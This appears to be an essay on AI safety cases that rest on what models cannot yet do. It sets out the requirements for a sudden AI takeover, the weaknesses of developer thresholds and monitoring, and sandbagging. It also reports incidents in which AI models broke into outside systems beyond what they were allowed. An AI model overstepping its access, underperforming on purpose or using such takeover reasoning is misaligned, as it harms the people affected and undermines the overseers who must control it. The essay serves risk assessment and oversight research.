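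The calculation has several weaknesses. The success rates are OpenAI's own estimates, many of the tasks involve code, and staff may have changed what they asked the agents to do as the models improved. The calculation understates progress if researchers gave the agents harder work in October than in March, and overstates it if researchers had learned to avoid tasks that the agents usually fail.

Other evidence also points to a lag more than to a permanent divide. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, from different starting levels, though its method requires tasks with measurable results. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had earlier tried to automate his own job. The models failed all of his tasks, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. By October 2026, Epoch AI had partly automated one routine task, making basic charts.

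Verifiability also doesn't explain the whole pattern. In OpenAI's figures, agents did best at monitoring training runs, which requires deciding whether something unusual matters, and worst at writing a type of code that engineers can usually test. The size of the existing system and the background knowledge required may matter as much as whether a program can check the result.

The disagreement may also depend on whether people measure the gap in hours or in months of delay. Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours for verifiable tasks and two and a half hours for everyday research, and both double every four months. After four months they are 80 hours and five hours, so the difference has doubled from 37.5 hours to 75. But everyday research is still four doublings, or 16 months, behind. The delay is more useful for an early warning because it indicates how long after a success on verifiable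 tasks to expect the same ability in work that depends on judgment.

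## Safety cases that rest on what AI cannot yet do

While AI systems remain weak at work that needs judgment, a developer can cite that weakness to argue that a model is safe. This is an inability argument, which claims that the model could not carry out a catastrophe even if it tried. It can form part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

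Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used inability arguments. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

### How the argument works

Applied to sudden takeover, the argument has four steps:

1. A sudden takeover needs a novel plan that works on the first real attempt.
2. A model that could make such a plan would do well on certain tests.
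3. This model did badly on those tests, although the testers tried to get its best performance.
4. Therefore this model could not carry out a sudden takeover.

The argument is attractive because it holds whatever the model's aims are, and aims are hard to check. But without tests of planning, a developer has no evidence for step 3.

When a model passes the tests, its developer can no longer use this argument. The model may still be harmless, as Fast Downward is, but the developer must now find a harder test that it fails, or argue that it has no harmful aims or that safeguards would stop it. A developer that had relied on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026 would have had to give up the argument by September, when GPT-6 Astra got an almost perfect score.

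An inability argument relies on low scores, so contamination, which raises scores, does it little harm. Failing to detect an ability the model has does much more. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance that a new model has the ability being tested, and that models without it score low 95% of the time. If models with the ability score low only 5% of the time, a low score reduces the 10% chance to 0.6%. If a poor harness makes capable models score low 40% of the time, a low score reduces it only to 4.5%, nearly eight times as high.

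Some inability arguments rely on models being unreliable. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, cites limited reliability on complex tasks to support the claim that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of its alignment. Small error rates add up over a long plan, as they did in SokoBench's corridors. If a model can't recover from mistakes, a 20-step plan succeeds 12% of the time when the model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and 82% of the time when that chance is 99%. An improvement in per-step reliability that looks small can therefore remove most of the protection.

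Unreliability also offers little protection against short plans, since a model with $r$ at 90% completes a two-step plan 81% of the time. Anthropic (2025) accepted this in a pilot risk report, finding strong reassurance against harms that require long, highly reliable execution but less against harms that could result from one-off actions. A sudden takeover has features of both, because the open strike would be short but the preparation could be long.

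### The thresholds at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Companies build inability arguments into their policies by setting capability thresholds. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model below every threshold poses an acceptable risk "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that, in the areas it tracked, its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that the models were safe to deploy.

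This table gives the thresholds that come closest to planning a takeover.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: Stealth and Situational Awareness | Its "instrumental reasoning abilities" let it understand its situation and get around basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Periodic risk assessments, and more safeguards if the risk from internal use is unacceptable |
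| Google DeepMind: automation of AI research, level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | A safety case before external or high-risk internal use, and very strong security |
| OpenAI: Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long sequence of actions, without human direction, that is enough for something like a major cyberattack | Possibly a report on safeguards against misalignment |
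| OpenAI: Critical cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devise and execute "novel strategies" for attacking such targets from a high-level goal | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Instrumental reasoning means working out which actions would serve a goal. The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, has no separate levels for it and uses the term only in the Stealth and Situational Awareness threshold. A model reaches that threshold when the company can no longer rule out a serious loss of human control, so by definition the company can't argue that a model at the threshold lacks the ability to cause one.

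The company looks for that point using "early warning evaluations", expert judgment and other information. It tries to give models the software and computing power that real users would give them, so that it is less likely to miss an ability. For its most serious thresholds, it also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to identify models that might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment.

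How far the alert threshold must sit below the dangerous level depends on the rate of progress. If an ability doubles every four months and assessments are six months apart, it grows by a factor of $2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$ between them, so the alert would have to go off at about 35% of the dangerous level. Such a margin works only if the ability grows steadily, and no reasonable margin would have covered the sudden jump on Mystery Blocksworld.

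Google DeepMind describes alert thresholds and requires safety cases only for its critical levels. Its Stealth and Situational Awareness threshold is a lower "tracked" level, so reaching the threshold most relevant to sudden takeover has weaker consequences than reaching the one for automated research. The company requires its full assessment only before a new model's first external release, although it recognises that a misaligned model could do harm during internal use.

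OpenAI's Long-range Autonomy category describes something close to a takeover plan, since it includes deceiving people when the plan requires it. But OpenAI treats this as a "research category", meaning that it is still studying the danger and has not set a level at which it must act. The safeguards report is a potential response for models that also have High or Critical abilities in an area OpenAI tracks fully, such as cybersecurity.

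OpenAI tracks a danger fully only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A sudden takeover would clearly be severe, new and hard to remedy. It is harder to show how one could happen and to measure progress towards it, and OpenAI said its account of the threat from long-range autonomy was not yet mature enough. The lack of a good test therefore helps explain why OpenAI has not set a firm threshold.

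OpenAI has already had to abandon one inability argument. It paused work on Astra in August 2026 because the model might have reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then relied on stronger safeguards to justify releasing the model.

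That description matches the part of the threshold about finding and exploiting flaws. It doesn't show that Astra can devise novel strategies, because a model needs only one of the two abilities to cross the threshold.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, but it still used the existing thresholds for its decision about Astra. Its newer guidance relies less on what AI cannot do. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, covers technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't have.

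### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also began with thresholds. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied each capability level to a set of safeguards. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It substantially revised the policy in February 2026.

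Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets rules for regular Risk Reports, including what they contain and how outsiders review them. In April, Anthropic had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic still has thresholds for the automation of AI research and for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons, and it updated both before its August report. For misalignment, the danger closest to sudden takeover, it makes a long argument with eight main claims. This approach lets the company weigh different kinds of evidence together, but outsiders can't point to one test result that would oblige it to act.

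### Novel planning is missing from the thresholds

None of the Google DeepMind or OpenAI thresholds is about novel planning in general. The OpenAI threshold that mentions "novel strategies" comes closest, but it covers only cyberattacks. Neither company uses a public planning benchmark in its thresholds, so a model could get a perfect score on PlanBench or ARC-AGI-3 without crossing any of them.

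Public benchmarks can still have an indirect effect. Google DeepMind looks at general capability benchmarks when it decides whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need another full assessment. A large jump in planning scores could contribute to that decision.

There are good reasons not to use public planning scores as triggers. Developers can train for the tests, and success at small games is weak evidence of danger. But if a company relies on private tests instead, outsiders have to trust its account of what the model failed to do, which makes external reviews more important.

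### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers February to July. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It had previously rated the risk "very low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a 2026 blog post).

Anthropic's eight claims offer three main kinds of reassurance. The first is an inability argument, that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The company also argues that severe misalignment is unlikely or would probably do little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

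On 20 October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

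The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A method that would produce a "low" result whether the risk was low or high gives no evidence that the risk is low. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If monitoring is weak, the conclusion depends even more on what the models can't do.

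Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR's other work, which was not part of the review, gives some idea of where models were still weak in 2026. In a June progress report, METR (2026) described agents inside AI companies finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. In November, METR found that none of the models' designs for new AI tests were useful. The clearest remaining limits are therefore in work that is hard to score automatically. An inability argument now has to rely on tests of that work, which are the slowest to run and the most open to dispute.

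Anthropic lists similar limitations, including that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. In either case, the finding about the July models could be wrong or provide little evidence about their successors.

The argument was already weaker in another part of the same report. Anthropic also rated the risk from automated AI research as low, but its best task-based tests had become saturated and so could no longer show that models lacked an ability. On 5 November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with access to extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

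That judgment came 16 weeks after the date it referred to. If abilities double every four months, they can nearly double in that time. An outside review can correct a company's mistake about its last models too late to influence how the company uses them.

When tests are saturated, developers can instead measure what models do for them. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that have already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and it may use information about its own research as evidence. Such evidence is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, but it appears only after the acceleration has begun, and the equivalent evidence for a sudden takeover would be an actual attempt.

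### Incidents that tests did not predict

Real incidents could show that an inability argument was wrong before a catastrophe does. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

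OpenAI's reasoning from inability clearly failed here. It had not used a safeguard because it thought the model was too weak to need one. It now requires monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning to train models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new system checks every token, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the compute used.

The incident is weaker evidence about planning. It shows that the model was better at breaking into computers than OpenAI had expected, but the model may have broken in just by persistently applying familiar techniques. To show that it had made a novel plan, someone would need to compare its steps with known attack methods and find that it had worked out a new combination in advance.

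OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports another failure of testing. The company gave some staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. It found that persistence helps a model solve hard, open-ended problems but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. The tests had missed how the model would behave over a long task, which isn't the same as missing an ability to plan.

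Anthropic's incidents are even weaker evidence that tests had missed an ability. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The tests were meant to measure this kind of skill, so the incidents mainly show that it also worked on real targets.

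The incidents do show that such evidence can be slow to reach the people who need it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the incidents, which it announced in July. In August, it discovered that the search had missed some records, including those containing the fourth. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not yet know about the incident when it published its inability claim about that model in February.

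## What results would make sudden takeover credible again

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low mainly because of what those models couldn't do. A judgement like that becomes outdated as models improve, so it matters which improvements should lead us to drop it.

A plan for sudden takeover would have to meet at least five demands. It would have to work under some unfamiliar rules, because nobody has seen how governments and companies respond to an attack of this kind. The open strike would have to work at the first real attempt. The plan would have to handle the people under attack adapting to it. The planner might wait months to learn whether an early step, such as winning a company's trust, had worked. Many agents would probably have to act at once in different places without giving the plan away.

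The table shows which of these demands each kind of test makes. "Partly" means a test makes the demand only weakly or only in some tasks.

| Test | Unfamiliar rules | One real attempt | Opponents who adapt | Late feedback | Many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench and similar | No, only new names | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
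| AutumnBench | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Slay the Spire 2, EBR-bench | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Poker and Diplomacy | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| METR's time horizon | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Open-world evaluations | Partly | No, people may help | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |

The biggest gaps are in the columns for opponents and for many agents. The strongest results in poker and Diplomacy came from specialised programs, so they are weak evidence about general-purpose models. Kapoor and colleagues describe a project in which hundreds of agents worked together to write a web browser with a million lines of code, but those agents operated openly and nobody was trying to stop them. Copies of one model may easily agree on a plan, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that systems that share a model can also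 make the same mistake at the same time.

No test combines all five demands, and meeting them together may be harder than meeting each one separately. For example, a planner who hears nothing for a month has to guess whether a step failed, is still under way, or has alerted an opponent who is keeping quiet.

### Reliability over many steps

Suppose that a plan has 100 steps, that each works 99% of the time regardless of the others, and that a single failure ruins the plan. The chance of success is

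$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

Now suppose that the system catches nine errors in ten and repairs them before they do any damage. Only one step in 1,000 then fails for good, and the chance of success becomes

$$0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the longest plan, $H$, that a system can complete with probability $s$ when each step succeeds with probability $p$:

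$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A system has a 50% chance of completing a plan of $H = 69$ steps if each step is 99% reliable, and of $H = 693$ steps if each is 99.9% reliable. Progress on short tasks can therefore look slow while the length of the plans a system can complete grows tenfold.

Sinha and colleagues also separated carrying out a plan from making one. They gave each model a list that matched common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so it had nothing to plan. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But even the best ordinary model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. GPT-5, a reasoning model, managed more than 2,100 steps. A model that fails at a long task may therefore have had a good plan and made a mistake while carrying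 it out, so such failures are weak evidence that it can't plan.

The software around a model can also make it far more reliable. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asked a small language model for each move separately and repeated the question until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right answer wins the vote with probability

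$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p$ at 99%, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives about 99%. The real system made no errors.

This method works only if someone divides the task into small steps in advance and the right answer is the most likely one at each step. Voting doesn't help if most of the copies share a false belief, for example about how an army would respond to an order. But the method does show that a planner can reconsider a step any number of times before acting, so only the action itself has to work the first time.

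### Why errors are not independent

The 100-step calculation assumes that the risk of an error is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this by inserting mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the model did on later turns. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It describes a different pattern in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and models rarely recovered in those runs.

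When errors cluster in this way, long plans succeed more often than they would if every run had the same error rate. Suppose half of all runs go perfectly and the other half have a 2% risk of failure at each step. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance of completing 100 steps is 57%, compared with 37% if every run had a 1% risk at each step. Testers who know only the average error rate can't calculate how often a long plan will work.

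The same uncertainty affects time horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that an AI agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a person, which would make a model's 99% horizon about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. Ord withdrew the suggestion in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible Weibull curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's.

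This table applies the three curves to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column assumes that all horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Curve | 99% horizon | Time until the 99% horizon reaches 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 35 minutes | 22 months |
| METR's, with GPT-5's slope | 9 minutes | 29 months |
| Weibull, at a twentieth of METR's figure | about half a minute | 45 months |

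Better ways of catching errors could shorten the delay of roughly two to four years, and an AI system might attempt a takeover with much less than a 99% chance of success.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't show whether the risk falls as a task goes on. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so averaging over them can produce a falling risk curve even if the risk rises within every task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao cites an analysis in which all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

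Another analysis that Zhao cites found that the horizon for four successes in four attempts was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If success depended only on task length and luck, GPT-5's slope would make that horizon about eight times shorter. So the split in GPT-5's results, between tasks it always completed and tasks it always failed, seems to be typical. The success of a plan with one attempt would then depend mainly on which kind of task it is.

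Retrying also raises a model's chance of success. If a model has an independent 50% chance at each attempt and can recognise success, five attempts give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Many of METR's tasks let a model retry in a similar way within a single run, but the open strike in a takeover would not.

An unreliable planner is still unsafe. A 37% chance of success might deter a cautious planner, but it would be an appalling risk for everyone else. If ten systems each independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 40%, though in practice the first failure would probably make people more vigilant.

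### Mathematical discoveries as evidence of novelty

In January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that current models could solve problems at about the level of a math contest. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine, this was the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

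OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems in August. One was whether, in games where two players share quantum states, winning every round becomes exponentially harder as they play more rounds at once. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, recalls working on that problem for a couple of years as a graduate student. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers.

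The models can't have memorised these answers, because nobody knew them. A proof is a sequence of permitted steps towards a goal, so finding one without a close precedent is a kind of novel planning. The models had surely trained on other proofs, but the discoveries were still new. These results refute the general claim that language models only retrieve approximate plans from memory.

Mathematics is still an unusually favourable setting for planning. The rules are known and fixed, a program can check every step exactly, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and nobody tries to stop a proof from working. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, also quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

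*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) compares that proof, which took months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance, with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took one prompt each. The October results are better evidence that a model can work alone. But one prompt can involve many attempts, because the model can try and discard arguments before it answers. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failures.

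In mathematics, the function that predicts the result of each step, which LeCun calls $f$, is exact, so a longer search can only help. An AI planning a takeover would have to search using its own imperfect predictions of what people would do. The more plans it considered, the more likely it would be to choose one that looked good only because a prediction was wrong. Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The proof is a good warning about the ability to search for a plan, but little evidence of the ability to predict an opponent.

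### Tripwires and candidate thresholds

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes a general method for deciding which abilities should trigger action. A tripwire capability is one that could pose a catastrophic risk and so would require strong, possibly costly precautions. It is the "if" in an if-then commitment: if a model has the capability, the developer must have the precautions in place and will delay the model if necessary.

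Karnofsky wants each tripwire to meet five criteria. It should describe an ability clearly enough to guide the design of a test. That ability should have a plausible account of how it could cause harm, possible damage of tens of billions of dollars or more, and some chance of appearing fairly soon. The precautions against it should also be hard to put in place.

He suggests six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion and one for automating AI research. He lists planning, coordination and evading oversight only as further possibilities. Sudden takeover clearly meets the criteria about damage and difficult precautions, but a test for it is much harder to describe.

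Karnofsky thinks that tests of AI research can partly fill the gap, because research requires many steps, creativity and responses to unexpected problems. He expects this ability to appear before more general research skills, since developers are working hard on it and experiments give quick feedback. That would make it a good early sign, but it could also cause a false alarm, because a model might do well at research with quick feedback and badly where results take months or people resist it. If AI systems greatly accelerated AI research, they would also reach every later threshold sooner.

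He also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of an ability that anyone could run in practice. If a model passes one, no practical test could show that it lacks the dangerous ability, so its developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Tests that are easier to run can check for skills a model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that fails those tests probably lacks the dangerous ability.

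The same approach suggests five thresholds for sudden takeover, from the least strict to the strictest.

| Threshold | What the system must do | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New games | Solve hidden games without instructions, about as efficiently as people | Systems that plan well only in small worlds with fixed rules | Systems that plan well in familiar real settings but badly in strange games |
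| Changed rules | Work out what follows from a rule change in several very different fields, before any new practice | Systems that predict well but lose track of long projects | Systems that need a little practice but learn very quickly |
| One attempt | Complete at least 90% of long, unfamiliar tasks with late feedback and no second try | Dependable systems that have never faced an opponent | Systems that succeed only a third of the time but would still be dangerous |
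| Live opponents | Reach a goal against skilled people who are trying to stop it and may change their defences | Systems that win exercises but lack access to anything important | Systems that lose to alert defenders but would beat unprepared ones |
| Full rehearsal | Direct many agents to seize control of a sealed copy of a large organisation, at the first attempt | Few | Systems that could exploit a weakness missing from the copy |

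GPT-6 Astra passed the first threshold in September 2026, but that isn't enough to conclude that it could take over. If a system also passed the second and third, sudden takeover would be credible enough to justify substantial preparation, because the system would have shown that it can simulate new situations and act on the results without a second try. If it passed the fourth as well, its use should be limited immediately. The full rehearsal is the most extreme test, and waiting for a model to pass it would leave almost no time to respond.

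The third threshold would be expensive to check. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 90% of the time, testers would need 29 successes in a row. For 99% reliability, they would need 299. If each task took a week and experts had to judge the result, few organisations could afford the tests. Testers could instead raise the alarm after three successes in ten attempts. This would cause more false alarms, but it would catch a system that succeeded worryingly often, even if its success rate was well under 90%.

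### How much warning the tests have given

Recent tests have differed widely in how long they took to go from weak or partial results to strong ones.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery Blocksworld | Under 5% | Over 50%, September 2024 | One new model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 38%, December 2025 | 92.5%, July 2026 | About 7 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 30%, July 2026 | 63%, September 2026 | About 2 months |
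| EBR-bench | No gain from practice, July 2026 | Perfect scores in over half of attempts, late September 2026 | Under 3 months |
| Mathematics | Contest level, January 2026 | A historically significant proof, May 2026 | 4 months |

These are times between two test results. The time between a test result and a real danger is what matters for safety, and nobody knows it. If an ability doubles every $d$ months, a threshold set at $1/m$ of the dangerous level gives a warning of

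$$d \log_2 m \text{ months}$$

With a doubling time of four months, the threshold must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level to give a year's warning. If a developer ran the test every three months and an outside review took another four, as METR's second review of Anthropic nearly did, testing and review might use up seven months of that year, leaving only five to act.

The formula also assumes steady growth, but ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in the abilities of leading models. Testing models during training would help, because testers might see part of a jump before the final model exists.

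### Disagreements about what the tests mean

There is strong evidence that AI has already passed the threshold for planning in new situations. Astra mastered unfamiliar games, usually in fewer moves than the human baseline, and the mathematical results show that the ability isn't limited to games.

The best reply is to accept all this and point out that neither the games nor the proofs had opponents who changed their behaviour, and that a failed attempt did little harm in either. This is a good reason to doubt that Astra could carry out a takeover. But accepting the results means giving up the original argument, which held that current AI systems lack counterfactual simulation. Its defenders now need a narrower premise, such as that AI systems can't reliably predict people who resist them, and they have much less evidence for that.

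A related view is that closed games show almost nothing about the open world. Even METR's tasks resemble games in some ways. Ord notes that they can be scored automatically, involve no other agents and put few limits on resources. Agents also have an obvious weakness outside the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues report that they still struggle to use a computer by looking at the screen, and that the tasks they can complete this way are ten to a hundred times shorter than those they can complete through text.

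But parts of the real world are quite like a closed game. Computer networks follow rules, and an attacker can often test an exploit on a copy before using it. Agents have also begun to work in open settings, such as a small office shop where Claude dealt with real customers and money. If AI performance on everyday research trails performance on verifiable tasks by about 16 months, as the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures suggested, success in closed settings may be an early sign of success in open ones.

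Other people would measure dangerous abilities directly instead of testing planning. Karnofsky suggests having cybersecurity experts attack consenting organisations with a model's help, and testing whether AI can change votes more cheaply than advertising. Interpreting the results doesn't require a theory of what puzzle performance implies, because a model that can help a modest team break into well-defended systems is dangerous in at least one way.

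Direct tests are probably the better guide to known dangers, but a novel plan might use a route no tester had thought of. It might also combine several abilities that are each below their threshold, such as moderate hacking skill, moderate persuasiveness and great patience. Direct tests are also slow and expensive, so developers can't run them on every version of a model. Cheap planning tests could help them decide when to run the direct tests.

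The rapid jumps in scores on Mystery Blocksworld and EBR-bench support the most pessimistic position, that no test can warn in time. A model may also underperform on purpose, which makes a low score less reassuring but a high score no less worrying. Sienicki and Sienicki add that tests may miss behaviour that appears only in real use.

This is a strong case against relying on the tests alone, but a short warning still helps people who have prepared for it. Karnofsky's if-then commitments are meant to ensure that developers prepare precautions before they need them. A company that already has monitoring and security in place can respond to an alarm within days. Even an alarm that comes too late for preparation shows a company that it should stop treating a model's inability as a safeguard.

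Access and weak defences may matter more than planning. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that no benchmark can establish that AI has become an existential threat, because the effects of an ability depend on a system's tools, resources and authority, and on the safeguards around it. A mediocre planner that controls a power grid could do more harm than a brilliant one that can only answer questions. An organisation may also keep the right to switch a system off but be unable to do so, because it has no other way to provide an essential service.

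A planning score means little without a description of what the system can access. Access is also easier to control than ability, since a company can withdraw a permission but can't easily remove a skill. But ability still matters, because a better planner can find ways to gain access that nobody gave it, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did. Defenders also need to know how capable an attacker to prepare for. Developers should therefore repeat their tests when they give a model new tools or authority, even if the model hasn't changed.
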